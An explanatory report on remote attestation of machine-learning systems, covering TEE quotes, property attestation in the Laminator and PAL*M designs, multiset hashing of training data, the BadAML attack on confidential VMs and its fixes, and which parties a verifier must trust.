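# Who a verifier must trust in remote attestation of machine-learning systems: hardware manufacturers, certifiers and others

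## What does an attestation about a model say, and what must be trusted first?

Remote attestation lets a computer produce signed evidence about the code and data on it, which someone elsewhere can check. It grew out of work on PC security in the early 2000s, and researchers have since applied it to machine learning. In a typical case, a company that sells a credit-scoring model tells a regulator that it trained the model on a certain dataset and that the model gets 81% of a test set right. The company won't show the regulator the model, which is its product, or the data, which are its customers' records. The company is called the prover because it makes the claim, and the regulator is called the verifier because it checks the claim.

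Lawmakers have begun to ask for statements of this kind. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) cites two examples. A draft US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would require operators to keep track of how representative their data are, and the proposed text of the EU's AI Act required "appropriate statistical properties" of datasets. Neither text set out a technical way to check. Providers mostly make such statements in model cards, short documents that they write about their own models, so readers must take the provider's word for everything in them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, offers to compute some metrics itself and sign the result, but the provider must hand over the model. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this service also cannot cover a confidential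 dataset, the training procedure, or an individual answer that a deployed model gives to a customer.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a hash can identify a file. The company can publish the hash of its dataset without revealing the records, because nobody can rebuild the file from the hash. It cannot later swap in other data under the same hash. Anyone with a copy of the file can compute its hash and check whether it matches the published one.

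A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key sk and publishes the matching public key pk. Signing a message m gives a signature σ = Sign(sk, m), which anyone can check by running Verify(pk, m, σ). A result of "true" means that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message, not that the message is correct. If the company signs "accuracy 81%" with its own key, the regulator learns nothing new, because it already knew that the company stood by the figure.

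A certificate is a statement, signed by one party, that a certain public key belongs to another. For instance, a regulator that knows Intel's key can accept the key of a particular Intel processor because Intel signed a certificate for it. Certificates can form a chain, each one certifying the key that signed the next, but the chain has to start from a key that the regulator already holds and accepts without relying on anyone's signature.

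These tools are enough to check who signed what. The verifier still needs a signer that runs on the company's own computer, next to the confidential model and data, but that the company does not control.

### A signer inside the processor

Chip manufacturers supply trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a part of a processor that runs code isolated from the rest of the machine and can attest to that code. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. In either case, the machine's operating system can start the protected code and pass data to it but cannot read or alter its memory. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving fair-lending figures to bank examiners using cryptography alone, calls TEEs the dominant industrial way to show compliance without revealing data. In the TEE approach,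 the bank runs its calculation inside the TEE, and the examiner relies on the hardware manufacturer's attestation.

An attestation starts with a measurement, a hash that identifies the code or data in use. SGX hashes the enclave's initial memory, so changing one line of the program changes the measurement. The machine then sends the measurement in a quote, a signed report that chains to the manufacturer's key. (AMD calls its version an attestation report.) An SGX quote also contains a hash of the program signer's public key, version numbers, a debug-mode marker, and a user-data field that the program fills. Machine-learning attestation depends on the user-data field because the program can put a hash of its results there.

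*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how TDX produces a quote in two steps. The processor first makes a report and protects it with a message authentication code, a tag computed with a secret key that stays on the machine. The report then passes through untrusted software to a special SGX enclave, the quoting enclave, which checks the tag to detect any tampering. Outsiders cannot check the tag themselves, so the quoting enclave issues a quote with an ordinary digital signature that anyone can verify.

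A quote on its own might be old. The company could run the approved software once, keep the quote, change the software and send the quote a month later. The usual remedy is challenge and response, which Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, set out in a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most of the internet's technical standards:

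1. The verifier sends a request with a nonce, a random number too long to guess. The request can also name the measurements that the verifier wants.
2. The machine collects the measurements and signs them together with the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signature, the identity of the signing machine, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values, that is, measurements known in advance to be good.

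The nonce proves that the machine signed after the challenge went out. *RFC 9334*, the IETF's attestation architecture (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023), cautions that the measurements themselves may be older, since a machine may have stored a value at start-up and signed it much later. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but many TEEs have no clock inside the protected area.

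Machine learning fits this pattern imperfectly, since a provider would like one piece of evidence to serve a regulator, an auditor and many customers. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore have a separate party, the initiator, send the challenge and collect the quote. Any number of verifiers can check the quote afterwards without contacting the machine. This seems to lose little when the claim is about training, because the training run is a past event and a quote about it does not go stale as a quote about a live server does.

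### From attesting code to attesting a property

In its early form attestation covered code only. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, a report from IBM's Zurich laboratory, walk through the procedure for a PC with a Trusted Platform Module, a small tamper-resistant chip. The first block of start-up code measures itself and then the next piece of software before handing over control, that piece measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Each measurement m enters a register in the chip by the rule

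new register value = H(old register value, m)

where H is a hash function. The final value depends on everything loaded and on the order of loading. The chip does not stop malicious code from running. But the code leaves a trace, because the register values that the chip signs no longer match the expected ones.

A verifier of such a quote must know the hash of every acceptable combination of software, and every patch adds another. The quote also discloses the machine's whole configuration. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, presented at the New Security Paradigms Workshop in September 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble worried that a film distributor unable to examine every configuration would accept only a few mainstream ones, shutting out users of Linux or OpenOffice. The distributor actually wants to know whether the machine has some property, such as strict separation between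 running programs.

Their answer was to attest the property. Ideally the chip would work out for itself which properties a configuration has, but they judged this difficult if not impossible in practice. So they brought in a trusted third party, which evaluates a configuration S offline and signs a property certificate stating that S provides property P. In one version of the protocol the verifier accepts only if all of the following hold:

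- the chip's signature on the configuration and the nonce is valid;
- the third party's signature on the property certificate is valid;
- the configuration in the certificate is the one that the chip signed;
- the property in the certificate is the one that the verifier asked for;
- the nonce is the verifier's own.

The machine can prove all this in zero knowledge, so the verifier is convinced without learning S. The verifier needs the chip's public key and also the third party's, because nobody could compute the property. Sadeghi and Stüble left open how the third party should evaluate a platform. They wanted the third party's misbehaviour to be detectable, even though everyone in the protocol has to trust it.

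Poritz and colleagues described a similar scheme in May 2004, with "property certifiers" as the third party. Bechtold's *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) compares Sadeghi and Stüble's proposal with the "semantic remote attestation" of Vivek Haldar and colleagues, who also wanted to avoid revealing the machine's configuration.

In 2023 Duddu and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning and called it ML property attestation. The property can concern the training data, the training process or a single answer. They studied the make-up of a training set, such as the share of records about women. They did not use TEEs, which they considered hard to deploy. In their method, the verifier trains many models on data with known proportions, then trains a classifier to guess the proportion from the weights in a model's first layer, and applies it to the prover's model. Because the classifier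 makes errors, they added a cryptographic fallback in which two servers repeat the training on data split so that neither server sees any record. The method involves no chip manufacturer, but the verifier must trust the two servers not to collude. The prover must also show the verifier its model's weights, which the credit-scoring company refuses to do.

The *LAMINATOR* paper, from an overlapping group, moved the work into a TEE. A measuring program, in practice a Python script, runs inside an SGX enclave. It reads and hashes the model and the data, computes the property, and has the result signed as part of a quote. For the accuracy claim above, the quote is evidence that a program with a known measurement, running on a genuine Intel processor, took a model and a test set, each identified by its hash, and produced the figure 81%.

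The hardware still attests only code. The quote becomes evidence of a property because the verifier knows what that code does. Duddu and colleagues state that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct. Their example is differential privacy, a training method that bounds how much a model can reveal about any one record. A quote can show that the provider ran a program for differentially private training, but it would look the same if a bug in that program made the promised bound fail.

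*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing systems attest a snapshot of the TEE as it started, plus whatever hashes the program inside supplies. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a library such as PyTorch can replace the model's weights after the program has hashed them, and the quote will not show it. The paper's remedy, EVOLVE, runs a monitor inside the confidential VM. The monitor checks writes to memory while the model handles a request, and it records a violation if code outside the requested operation tries to touch the output. On average, EVOLVE multiplied the time per request by 1.07 for decision trees and by 2.13 for small neural networks.

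### The IETF's roles

Older papers use the terms "challenger" and "attestor", while newer ones use "prover" and "verifier". Birkholz and colleagues offer a common vocabulary that defines each role by the messages it produces and consumes. Five of these roles matter here.

| Role | Task | Counterpart in ML property attestation | In the credit-scoring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The prover's TEE, with the measuring program in it | A processor running the accuracy script |
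| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | The verifier | The regulator |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | Usually the verifier again | The regulator, or a bank that wants to buy the model |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The TEE manufacturer | Intel |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good measurements | A certifier of the measuring program | A body that has reviewed the accuracy script |

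The attester is a device, and the prover is the company behind it, which is the party with a reason to cheat. One organisation may hold several roles. In the IETF's typical case, a manufacturer is both endorser and reference value provider, which makes sense when a verifier is checking whether a laptop runs the maker's own firmware. In machine learning, different organisations tend to hold these two roles, because a hardware maker has no particular standing to say which Python script measures fairness properly.

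A body that vouches for a dataset does not exactly fit any role in the scheme. The closest is the reference value provider, since the body signs a statement that a file with a certain hash is, say, the standard test set. But its claim is about where the records came from or what they are fit for, which has nothing to do with the device.

### Two roots of trust

Every chain of checks ends in a root of trust, a key or component that the verifier accepts without further proof and on which other checks depend. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *roots of trust* in its glossary as hardware, firmware and software that perform critical security functions, and requires them to be secure by design because their trustworthiness is assumed. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components about which the machine produces no evidence, so the verifier has only an endorser's word for them. Both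 definitions refer to parts of the machine, but writers on machine learning usually use "root" to mean a public key stored by the verifier, which the IETF calls a trust anchor.

*LAMINATOR*, by Duddu and colleagues, names two roots of trust, both signature verification keys, and treats everything else on the prover's platform as hostile. One key belongs to the manufacturer of the TEE, such as Intel, which certifies the keys that enclaves use to sign. The other belongs to trusted certifiers, such as CIFAR, the Canadian research institute whose name is on a well-known set of test images. A certifier can attest a computed property on its own authority instead of the TEE's, and can certify things that no program could compute, such as the provenance of a dataset.

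The manufacturer's key supports the company's claim that a certain program computed a score of 81% from a model and a test set with certain hashes. It doesn't support the claims that the test set is fair or that the training records came from where the company says. For those, the regulator needs a certifier's signature. Without one, the regulator has an accurate score on a test set of unknown quality.

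The designers' count of two trusted parties is loose even on their own terms. "Trusted certifiers" covers bodies that vouch for datasets, for models and for measuring programs, and these may be different bodies that are not equally careful. The language-model system of Chantasantitam and colleagues runs on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor attached to an Intel machine, so its verifier must trust both Nvidia and Intel. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, so the verifier must trust the operator, the party that houses and runs the machine, not to make such attacks, although no operator signs anything in their design. The following sections examine whether two is the right count.

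## What may the adversary control, and how is untrusted software kept in check?

The number of parties a verifier must trust depends on how much a dishonest prover can do to its own machine. The credit-scoring company owns or rents the computer that runs the measuring program. Its administrators install the operating system, decide what is on the disk and relay every message in and out. An attestation is useful only if it stays reliable when those administrators try to cheat. Designers therefore state an adversary model, which lists what the attacker controls, what the designers assume works correctly, and which attacks they exclude.

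The table compares the adversary models of Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues, and PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues published in January 2026. The H100 graphics processor in PAL\*M has its own TEE. A hypervisor is software that starts virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. A side channel is a leak through timing, power use or patterns of memory access.

| | Laminator | PAL\*M |
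|---|---|---|
| Protected environment | Intel SGX enclave | Intel TDX confidential VM with an Nvidia H100 |
| Operating system | Under the prover's control | Host's system under the prover's control; the guest's system runs inside the confidential VM |
| Hypervisor | Under the prover's control | Under the prover's control, including the launch of the confidential VM |
| Disk | Under the prover's control | Under the prover's control |
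| Network | No separate statement | Adversary carries every message and can change or inject any |
| Assumed to work | SGX isolation and attestation; the manufacturer's key; the certifiers | TDX processor and module; the quoting enclave; the H100 hardware |
| Side channels | No concern if they leak data; the manufacturer's problem if they leak attestation keys | A separate problem with its own defences |
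| Physical attacks | No mention in the adversary model | Out of scope |
| Denial of service | No mention in the adversary model | Out of scope |

The excluded attacks matter here because the attacker may own the machine. As Duddu and colleagues argue for Laminator, a side channel that leaks the model or the data does not harm the verifier, who only wants to know whether the result is correct. A leaked attestation key is far worse because whoever holds it can sign any figure, and they rely on the manufacturer to keep the key safe. PAL\*M excludes physical attacks, such as putting an interposer between processor and memory or swapping the graphics processor. That exclusion is hard to justify when the prover keeps the machine in its own building, and researchers have already forged quotes with interposers.

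### What a dishonest prover would want to claim

Duddu and colleagues list the falsehoods that a prover might want a verifier to accept:

- It trained the model with a certain architecture and configuration, when it used others.
- It trained on a dataset with the required make-up, when it used one without it.
- The model reached a certain score for accuracy, fairness or robustness, when it did not.
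- The model gave a certain answer to a customer's input, when the answer came from somewhere else.

A prover might also want to deny an answer that its model really gave. If the credit model turned down an applicant for a bad reason, the company could claim that the output belonged to a different input. An attestation that ties together the input, the model and the answer rules that out.

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe several ways a prover could attempt such a falsehood in PAL\*M. The prover can start a virtual machine image with a backdoor, but the TDX module measures the image before launch, so the quote will contain the wrong measurement. If the prover attaches an ordinary graphics processor without a TEE, the evidence will lack the token in which an H100 attests its firmware and settings. The prover can also resend an old quote, but the challenge inside it will show that it is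 old. Finally, the prover can alter the request on its way in, for instance by naming a different operation. PAL\*M hashes the request only after loading it into protected memory, so the quote shows what the program actually received.

They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches through every sequence of messages an attacker on the network could produce, assuming nobody can break the hash function or the signatures. They set six goals, including that the signing keys stay secret, that every accepted quote came from the quoting enclave, and that the reported output is the result of running the requested operation on the hashed input. Tamarin verified four versions of the protocol, covering datasets in memory and on disk and public and private outputs, each in at most 90 seconds. They modeled the graphics processor and the confidential VM as a single trusted unit, and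 assumed the VM is honest once the TDX module has measured it.

### Data that changes between measurement and use

Those defences work for data that is in protected memory when the program hashes it, but training data is usually stored on disk, which the adversary controls.

Suppose the measuring program reads the file of customer records once to compute its hash, then again to train the model. Between the two reads, the host can replace a balanced dataset with a skewed one. The quote will then contain the hash of the balanced dataset even though the model was trained on the skewed one, and every signature will still be valid. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. To prevent it, the program has to hash the same bytes it uses, and how it does this depends on the kind and amount of data.

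For program files, Laminator relies on Gramine, software that lets an unmodified application such as Python run inside an SGX enclave. A configuration file called the manifest lists the files that the application may open. During the build, Gramine's tools hash every file that the manifest marks as "trusted" and write the hashes into the manifest, which is part of the enclave's measurement. Gramine checks a trusted file against its hash on each access, so it detects if the host has replaced the file. One measurement therefore covers the measuring script, PyTorch (the machine-learning library it uses) and everything else the enclave needs to run.

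The manifest can also mark files as "allowed", which lets the application open them without any check. Anyone who reviews a measuring program therefore has to read its manifest as well as its code.

Laminator hashes datasets and models while it runs. If datasets were instead on the list of trusted files, every new one would change the enclave's measurement, and the verifier would need a new reference value. Laminator wraps the Python function that opens files. The wrapper copies the file into the enclave's memory and hashes it in the same pass. PyTorch can then read records from the copy in any order, and the host can no longer tamper with them. For a directory with many files, the wrapper checks each file's hash against a list, so one short measurement can represent the whole directory and the files need not all stay in memory.

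Attestation added little time in tests by Duddu and colleagues. They used Laminator to attest the make-up of a set of face images by race and sex. Hashing the 100 MB of images took 1.1 seconds, and the job took 54 seconds without attestation. For training, attestation never added more than 0.32% to the running time.

Language models need far more data. The Pile, a collection of training text, takes up over 800 GB, while the confidential VM in the PAL\*M prototype had 128 GB of memory. Common training software therefore uses memory mapping, which lets a program read a file on disk as if it were in memory. The operating system fetches each record when the program reads it. Hashing the whole file first would still let the host tamper with the training data, because it could serve the genuine records for the hash and different ones for the training. Chantasantitam and colleagues find this weakness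 in Atlas, an earlier system that hashes whole files.

So the program has to hash each record as it arrives. But training software shuffles the records, and a chain of hashes, like the one in a PC's Trusted Platform Module, gives a different result for each order. The verifier would therefore have no fixed value to compare with the quote.

### A hash that ignores order

PAL\*M solves this with a multiset hash. A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does. Let B be the set of all possible records, written as strings of bits, let M be the multiset of records that the program has read, and let M_b be the number of times that record b occurs in M. A function h turns each record into an element of GF(q), a number system with q elements. When q is a prime, GF(q) consists of the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, and multiplication works "modulo q": multiply as usual,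 divide by q and keep the remainder. The multiset hash is

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b), with the product taken over all b in B.

The program multiplies the hashes of all the records it has read. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the combined hash doesn't depend on the order in which the program read the records.

Suppose q is 101 and three records have hashes 7, 12 and 30. Reading them in that order gives 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 × 30 = 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. Reading the last record first gives 30 × 7 = 210, which leaves 8, and then 8 × 12 = 96. The other four orders also give 96. If the host withholds the second record and serves the first one twice, the program gets 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470, which leaves 56 instead of 96, so the verifier detects the change.

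The modulus in this example is so small that an adversary could easily find other records that multiply to 96. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime. The security of the hash then depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which has no publicly known practical solution at that size. The program only has to store the running product, so its memory use does not grow with the dataset. Several processors can also hash separate parts of a dataset and multiply their results at the end.

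If a hash ignores order, the host can also change the order on purpose without being detected. Suppose the host returns record 2 when the program requests record 1, and later returns record 1 when the program requests record 2. Each record still enters the product once, and the result is still 96. But the host, rather than the program's random shuffle, now determines the order in which the model receives the records, which can affect traits such as fairness.

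PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the index that the program asked for, as h(d_i | i), where d_i is the record, i is the index, and the bar joins the two strings in that order. Suppose the three records with their proper indices now hash to 7, 12 and 30. After the swap, the program hashes record 2 with index 1 and record 1 with index 2. These new strings have unrelated hashes, say 45 and 88. The product 45 × 88 × 30 leaves a remainder of 24, so the verifier, who expects 96, rejects the quote.

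Chantasantitam and colleagues prove by hand that the method is as strong as the multiset hash. The genuine dataset contains exactly one element for each index. If the host gets a wrong record accepted under some index, the multiset that the program read differs from the genuine one at that index but has the same hash. The hash is supposed to make finding two such multisets infeasible.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once, which suits work on a full dataset. For a program that reads only some of the records, PAL\*M suggests a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash remains at the top. Checking one record among n takes about log₂ n steps, or 27 for a dataset of 74 million records. Certifiers usually publish ordinary hashes, so PAL\*M can also attest that an ordinary hash and a multiset hash came from the same data.

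### What the multiset hash costs

The multiset hash is slow because every record requires arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it on a 74-million-record version of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. With the dataset in memory, PAL\*M took 339 minutes to compute how an attribute, such as word length, is distributed across the collection. With the dataset memory-mapped, it took 577 minutes, compared with 332 minutes for the same memory-mapped job without measurement. The researchers report an overhead of 42.5%, which is the added time as a share of the 577-minute total. Relative to the 332-minute baseline, the job took about 74% longer.

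Heavier jobs suffer much less. All the times below are for memory-mapped data, and the last column gives the increase over the baseline.

| Operation | Without measurement | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute distribution, all of BookCorpus | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Preprocessing, one hundredth of BookCorpus | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on BookCorpus | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
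| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) on 52,000 instructions | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |

Hashing takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record whatever the job, so its relative overhead depends on how much else the program does with the record. The overhead is highest for computing statistics about a dataset, but a prover only has to compute them once and can reuse the quote whenever it uses the dataset.

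BookCorpus would have fitted in memory, where ordinary hashing took three seconds of the 339 minutes. A prover should therefore load its data into memory when it fits and use the multiset hash when it doesn't. An elliptic-curve version of the multiset hash cut measurement overhead by 47%. The tested variant takes slightly longer on some records than on others, so someone timing it could learn something about the data. The paper therefore recommends it only for public datasets.

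### Code that the host supplies

A confidential VM receives more from the host than the data its programs request. It contains a whole operating system, which normally reads the number of processors, their capabilities and the time from the machine. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies this information.

*Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020), a study of AMD's encrypted virtual machines, attributes the problem to interfaces that engineers designed to protect the hypervisor from a hostile virtual machine. When the hypervisor itself is untrusted, the virtual machine has to check everything it receives. In the study, the hypervisor gave false information about the processor's features and the time, which disabled defences in the virtual machine's kernel (the core of its operating system) that depend on random numbers.

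A more general attack of this kind, BadAML, uses the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI), the standard through which firmware describes a computer's hardware to the operating system. The description comes in tables. Some tables contain small programs in a bytecode called AML, which the kernel runs in a built-in interpreter, and those programs can read and write any address in memory. This is reasonable on a laptop, whose maker wrote the firmware and the tables. In a virtual machine, the tables come from the host. Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *BadAML*, showed what a hostile host can do with them:

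1. The host starts the approved image, and the processor measures it.
2. The host passes in ACPI tables that contain hostile AML.
3. The guest's kernel, which is genuine, runs the AML.
4. The AML overwrites code in the guest's private memory.
5. The guest's quote still contains the approved measurement.

In the credit-scoring case, the company could alter the accuracy script after launch to make it report 95%, and the quote would still identify the approved script. The hardware would have worked as Intel or AMD promised, since nobody broke the encryption or forged a signature.

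The attack works on both Linux and Windows guests. Takekoshi and colleagues first presented it in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024), a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference. They did not control the hosts of the cloud machines they tested, so they loaded the hostile table from inside the guest. They also relied on fixed memory addresses. Meyer removed both limitations in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (2026). Meyer works at Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, a product for running applications in confidential VMs. On machines the company controlled, the team passed the table in from the host and overwrote a file in the guest's private memory.

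BadAML does not threaten Laminator, because on an SGX machine the kernel that runs AML is outside the enclave and is already assumed to be hostile. PAL\*M, however, has a whole guest kernel inside its trust boundary. Its formal proof does not rule out the attack, because the Tamarin model launches a VM from an image and assumes that the image determines what will run.

TDX can help a verifier detect the attack, because the guest's firmware can record a hash of the ACPI tables in a runtime measurement register, which the quote includes. This measurement is why the flaw affected Contrast's AMD versions but not its TDX version, according to Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, a copy of the product's security advisory. But the hash helps only a verifier who knows its expected value. Chantasantitam and colleagues tell the verifier to check the VM image, the TDX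 module and the graphics processor, and do not mention the tables. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, notes that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for its tables.

### Fixes for BadAML

Switching ACPI off closes the channel completely, but Meyer rejected this option because it prevents the guest from finding additional processors and many devices. The team at Edgeless Systems also tried filtering the tables in the guest's firmware, but gave this up because the rules grew complicated and the host's software could rewrite a table after the check, which is the measure-then-use problem again.

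Alternatively, the verifier could check the tables' hash. The tables vary with memory size, processor count and attached devices, so each configuration needs its own reference value, and somebody has to examine the AML behind each one. Takekoshi and colleagues ask who could audit tables that come from an untrusted cloud, and how.

Software can do part of the work. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* describes a tool that repeats the measurement process on a machine without TDX and calculates the register values to expect for dstack, an operating system for confidential VMs. AMD recommends that its customers either measure the tables or clean them, but in July 2026 Meyer judged that the AMD tools for measuring them were not ready for production.

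The most practical fix so far is a sandbox inside the guest's kernel. Before AML reads or writes a page of memory, the interpreter checks whether the page is encrypted and blocks the access if it is. Hostile AML can still run, but it can reach only the unencrypted pages that the guest shares with the host, which the host could already read and change.

Takekoshi and colleagues tested the sandbox on 18 configurations of confidential VMs from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, with both AMD and Intel processors. It stopped the attack, and legitimate AML still worked because it used only unencrypted memory. Each memory access by AML took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but the total delay is negligible because AML accesses memory rarely, and mostly at start-up.

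Edgeless Systems built a simpler version into Contrast. Positive Technologies' database entry *PT-2026-29914 · Go · Github.Com/Edgelesssys/Contrast* (March 2026) lists the flaw's severity as 8.4 out of 10. Foing proposed a similar check for Linux in general in the kernel patch *ACPI* (April 2026).

With a sandbox, the verifier no longer needs a reference value for every set of tables. The sandbox is part of the guest's kernel, so the kernel's measurement covers it. The verifier then relies on whoever supplies that kernel's reference value to have made sure the sandbox is present and works.

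### True results that the prover has selected

A prover can also mislead with true quotes, ones that come from an approved program on genuine hardware and contain only correct hashes. It controls the host, so it decides how often the measuring program runs and can discard any quote it dislikes. Suppose the program tests the credit model on 1,000 customers drawn at random, and the model is right about 80% of all customers. The score will vary by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the company runs the program twenty times and publishes only the best result, it can expect to show about 82.4%.

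A fixed test set removes this source of luck, because a typical credit model will get the same score on it every time. The company can then train fifty versions that differ only in their random starting values and attest the one that happens to do best on that test set.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which gives the prover even more opportunity to pick a favorable result. A company that must show that its chatbot refuses a dangerous request could repeat the request until the chatbot refuses.

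Duddu and colleagues' list of false claims does not include this kind of selection, and strictly speaking the published claim is not false. PAL\*M leaves denial of service out of scope, which makes sense if the concern is an outsider shutting the machine down. But an adversarial prover can select which results to publish by stopping some runs or withholding their results.

Chantasantitam and colleagues offer two partial remedies for repeated attempts at an attested answer. The verifier can publish nonces that expire, which limits the time the prover has to try again. In their tests, a single attested answer from Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds. At that speed, a nonce valid for ten minutes would leave time for thirteen attempts on one machine, and more if the prover has several. The verifier can also require attestations of whole chat sessions, which include a hash of all earlier questions and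 answers. A repeated question then shows up in the history, unless the prover opens a new session for each attempt.

For most other claims, PAL\*M recommends a timestamp as the challenge, since one quote has to serve many verifiers. A timestamp helps to date a run but does not limit the number of runs. PAL\*M's quote contains the operation, the challenge and the hashes of inputs and outputs, but no count of earlier attempts. A counter inside the confidential VM would not help much by itself, because the host could start a fresh VM with the counter at zero. Publishing quotes in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can edit afterwards, does not reveal quotes the company never submitted.

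Medical researchers face the same temptation, and many register a trial before they run it. A regulator could likewise require the company to name the model and test set in advance, by their hashes, and to account for every nonce it receives, so that a missing result counts against it. Every other verifier would then also have to trust whoever issues the nonces and keeps the register.

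## How does a verifier check a claim, and whose word backs each step?

A quote covers one run of one measuring program. The claims that matter to a customer usually depend on several runs, so the prover must supply several quotes, and the verifier must check that they all concern the same model and data.

For example, one of the models that Duddu and colleagues used to test Laminator predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data came from the 1994 US Census and had 48,842 records with 42 attributes each. They used half of the records for training and half for testing. The larger of their two Census models, a neural network with 308,482 parameters, got 81.09% of the test records right.

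Suppose the credit-scoring company uses this model, and a bank sends it a loan applicant's record. The company returns the answer "over $50,000". It claims that the answer came from this model, that it trained the model on data with 33% women (a figure made up for this example), and that the model scored 81.09% on a certified test set. The bank, as the verifier, has the applicant's record and the answer, but not the model or the training data.

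### Four attestations and the hashes that link them

Laminator uses a separate enclave for each of the four operations behind this claim. In the table, h(x) is the hash of x, and Sign_att(…) is a quote that covers the items in brackets. D_tr is the training data, D_te the test data, M the finished model, M_ar its architecture, and T the training settings, such as the learning rate. I is the applicant's record and O is the answer.

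| Attestation | What the enclave signs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Sign_att("DistAtt", 33% women, h(D_tr)) | The training file has this sex ratio |
| Proof of training | Sign_att("PoT", h(M), h(M_ar), h(D_tr), h(T)) | Training on this file produced this model |
| Accuracy | Sign_att("AccAtt", h(M), h(D_te), 81.09%) | This model got this score on this test file |
| Input-model-output | Sign_att("IOAtt", h(M), h(I), h(O)) | This model gave this answer to this record |

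Each enclave writes its result to a short JSON text file and puts a hash of that file in the quote's user-data field. The company sends the bank both the file and the quote.

The bank joins the four attestations by comparing hashes:

- h(D_tr) is in the distribution attestation and in the proof of training, so the file with 33% women is the one that the company trained on.
- h(M) is in the proof of training, the accuracy attestation and the input-model-output attestation, so the model that came out of the training run is also the one that took the test and answered the bank.
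- The bank computes h(I) and h(O) from its own copies of the record and the answer.

The bank can do this without seeing the model, because it only needs to know that the hashes are equal. The hashes of the architecture and the training settings aren't needed for this claim. They would matter if, for example, the company also claimed to have used a certain number of training passes. It would then have to show the bank the settings file.

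The training program hashes the file before preprocessing it, so a program that then dropped half of the women's records would still sign the same h(D_tr). The bank relies on whoever reviewed the program to have ruled this out.

### Two certificates from outside the enclaves

None of the attestations so far shows that D_te is a sensible test set or that the measuring programs work, so the company has to add two certificates. Duddu and colleagues call the whole package an assertion bundle.

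A dataset certifier signs h(D_te), the hash of the test set, together with a statement such as "standard Census income test set". The accuracy attestation contains the same hash, which links it to the certifier's statement.

The other certificate links an enclave's measurement to the kinds of claims the enclave may make. Duddu and colleagues call its signer an endorser. In this report's terms, the signer is a certifier of the measuring program. The example has four enclaves with four measurements, so this certifier has to approve four programs. In the proof of concept, the researchers wrote the approved measurements directly into the verifier's software, so anyone who runs that software accepts the researchers' judgement of the programs.

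Each approved measurement comes with a template for the JSON file. The template for the accuracy program might fix the name of the metric as "accuracy" and leave the value open. An open field accepts any value, and every other field must match exactly. If the company got the sex-ratio program to output an accuracy figure, the bank's software would reject it, because the template for that program has no such field. Templates cannot contain decimal numbers, because computers may round them differently, so 81.09% has to be written as text.

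Even the complete bundle doesn't show that the training set and the test set are separate. Their hashes differ, but two files with different hashes can still share most of their records. If the certifier has published the test set, the company could add it to the training data and get a much better score. The company could show that the sets are separate with a fifth attestation, from a program that counts the records the two files share, since Laminator can attest anything a Python script can compute.

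### The check in order

The table sets out the bank's procedure. The bank repeats the first five steps for each of the four quotes.

| Step | What the bank checks | Party it relies on | What goes wrong if that party fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature chain | The quote's signature leads back to Intel's key | Intel | Anyone with a leaked or wrongly certified key can sign any figure |
| 2. Revocation and patch status | Intel has not revoked the key, and the machine has its security patches | Intel, and whoever supplies the bank's copy of Intel's lists | The bank accepts quotes from a machine with a known weakness |
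| 3. Freshness | The quote contains a recent challenge | Whoever issues the challenge or runs the clock | An old quote passes for a new one |
| 4. Program measurement | The measurement belongs to an approved program | Certifier of the measuring program | A faulty or rigged program produces wrong figures with valid signatures |
| 5. Template match | The JSON file has the hash in the quote and fits the program's template | Certifier of the measuring program | A program makes claims that nobody reviewed it for |
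| 6. Dataset and model hashes | The hashes agree across the bundle and with the bank's own copies | Nobody, as long as the hash function is sound | The company can combine quotes about different models or datasets |
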